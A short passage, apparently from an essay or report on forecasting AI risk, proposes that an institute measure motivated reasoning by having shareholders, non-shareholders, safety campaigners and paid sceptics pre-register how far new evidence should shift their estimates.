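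To learn more about motives, the institute could repeat its project with frontier-company staff who own shares, staff who don't, safety campaigners and paid sceptics. Before seeing new evidence, they would write down how far each possible result should change their estimates. If the shareholders then changed their estimates less than they had said they should after bad news about their company's models, and the campaigners did the same after good news, readers could measure bias without knowing who was right about AI.
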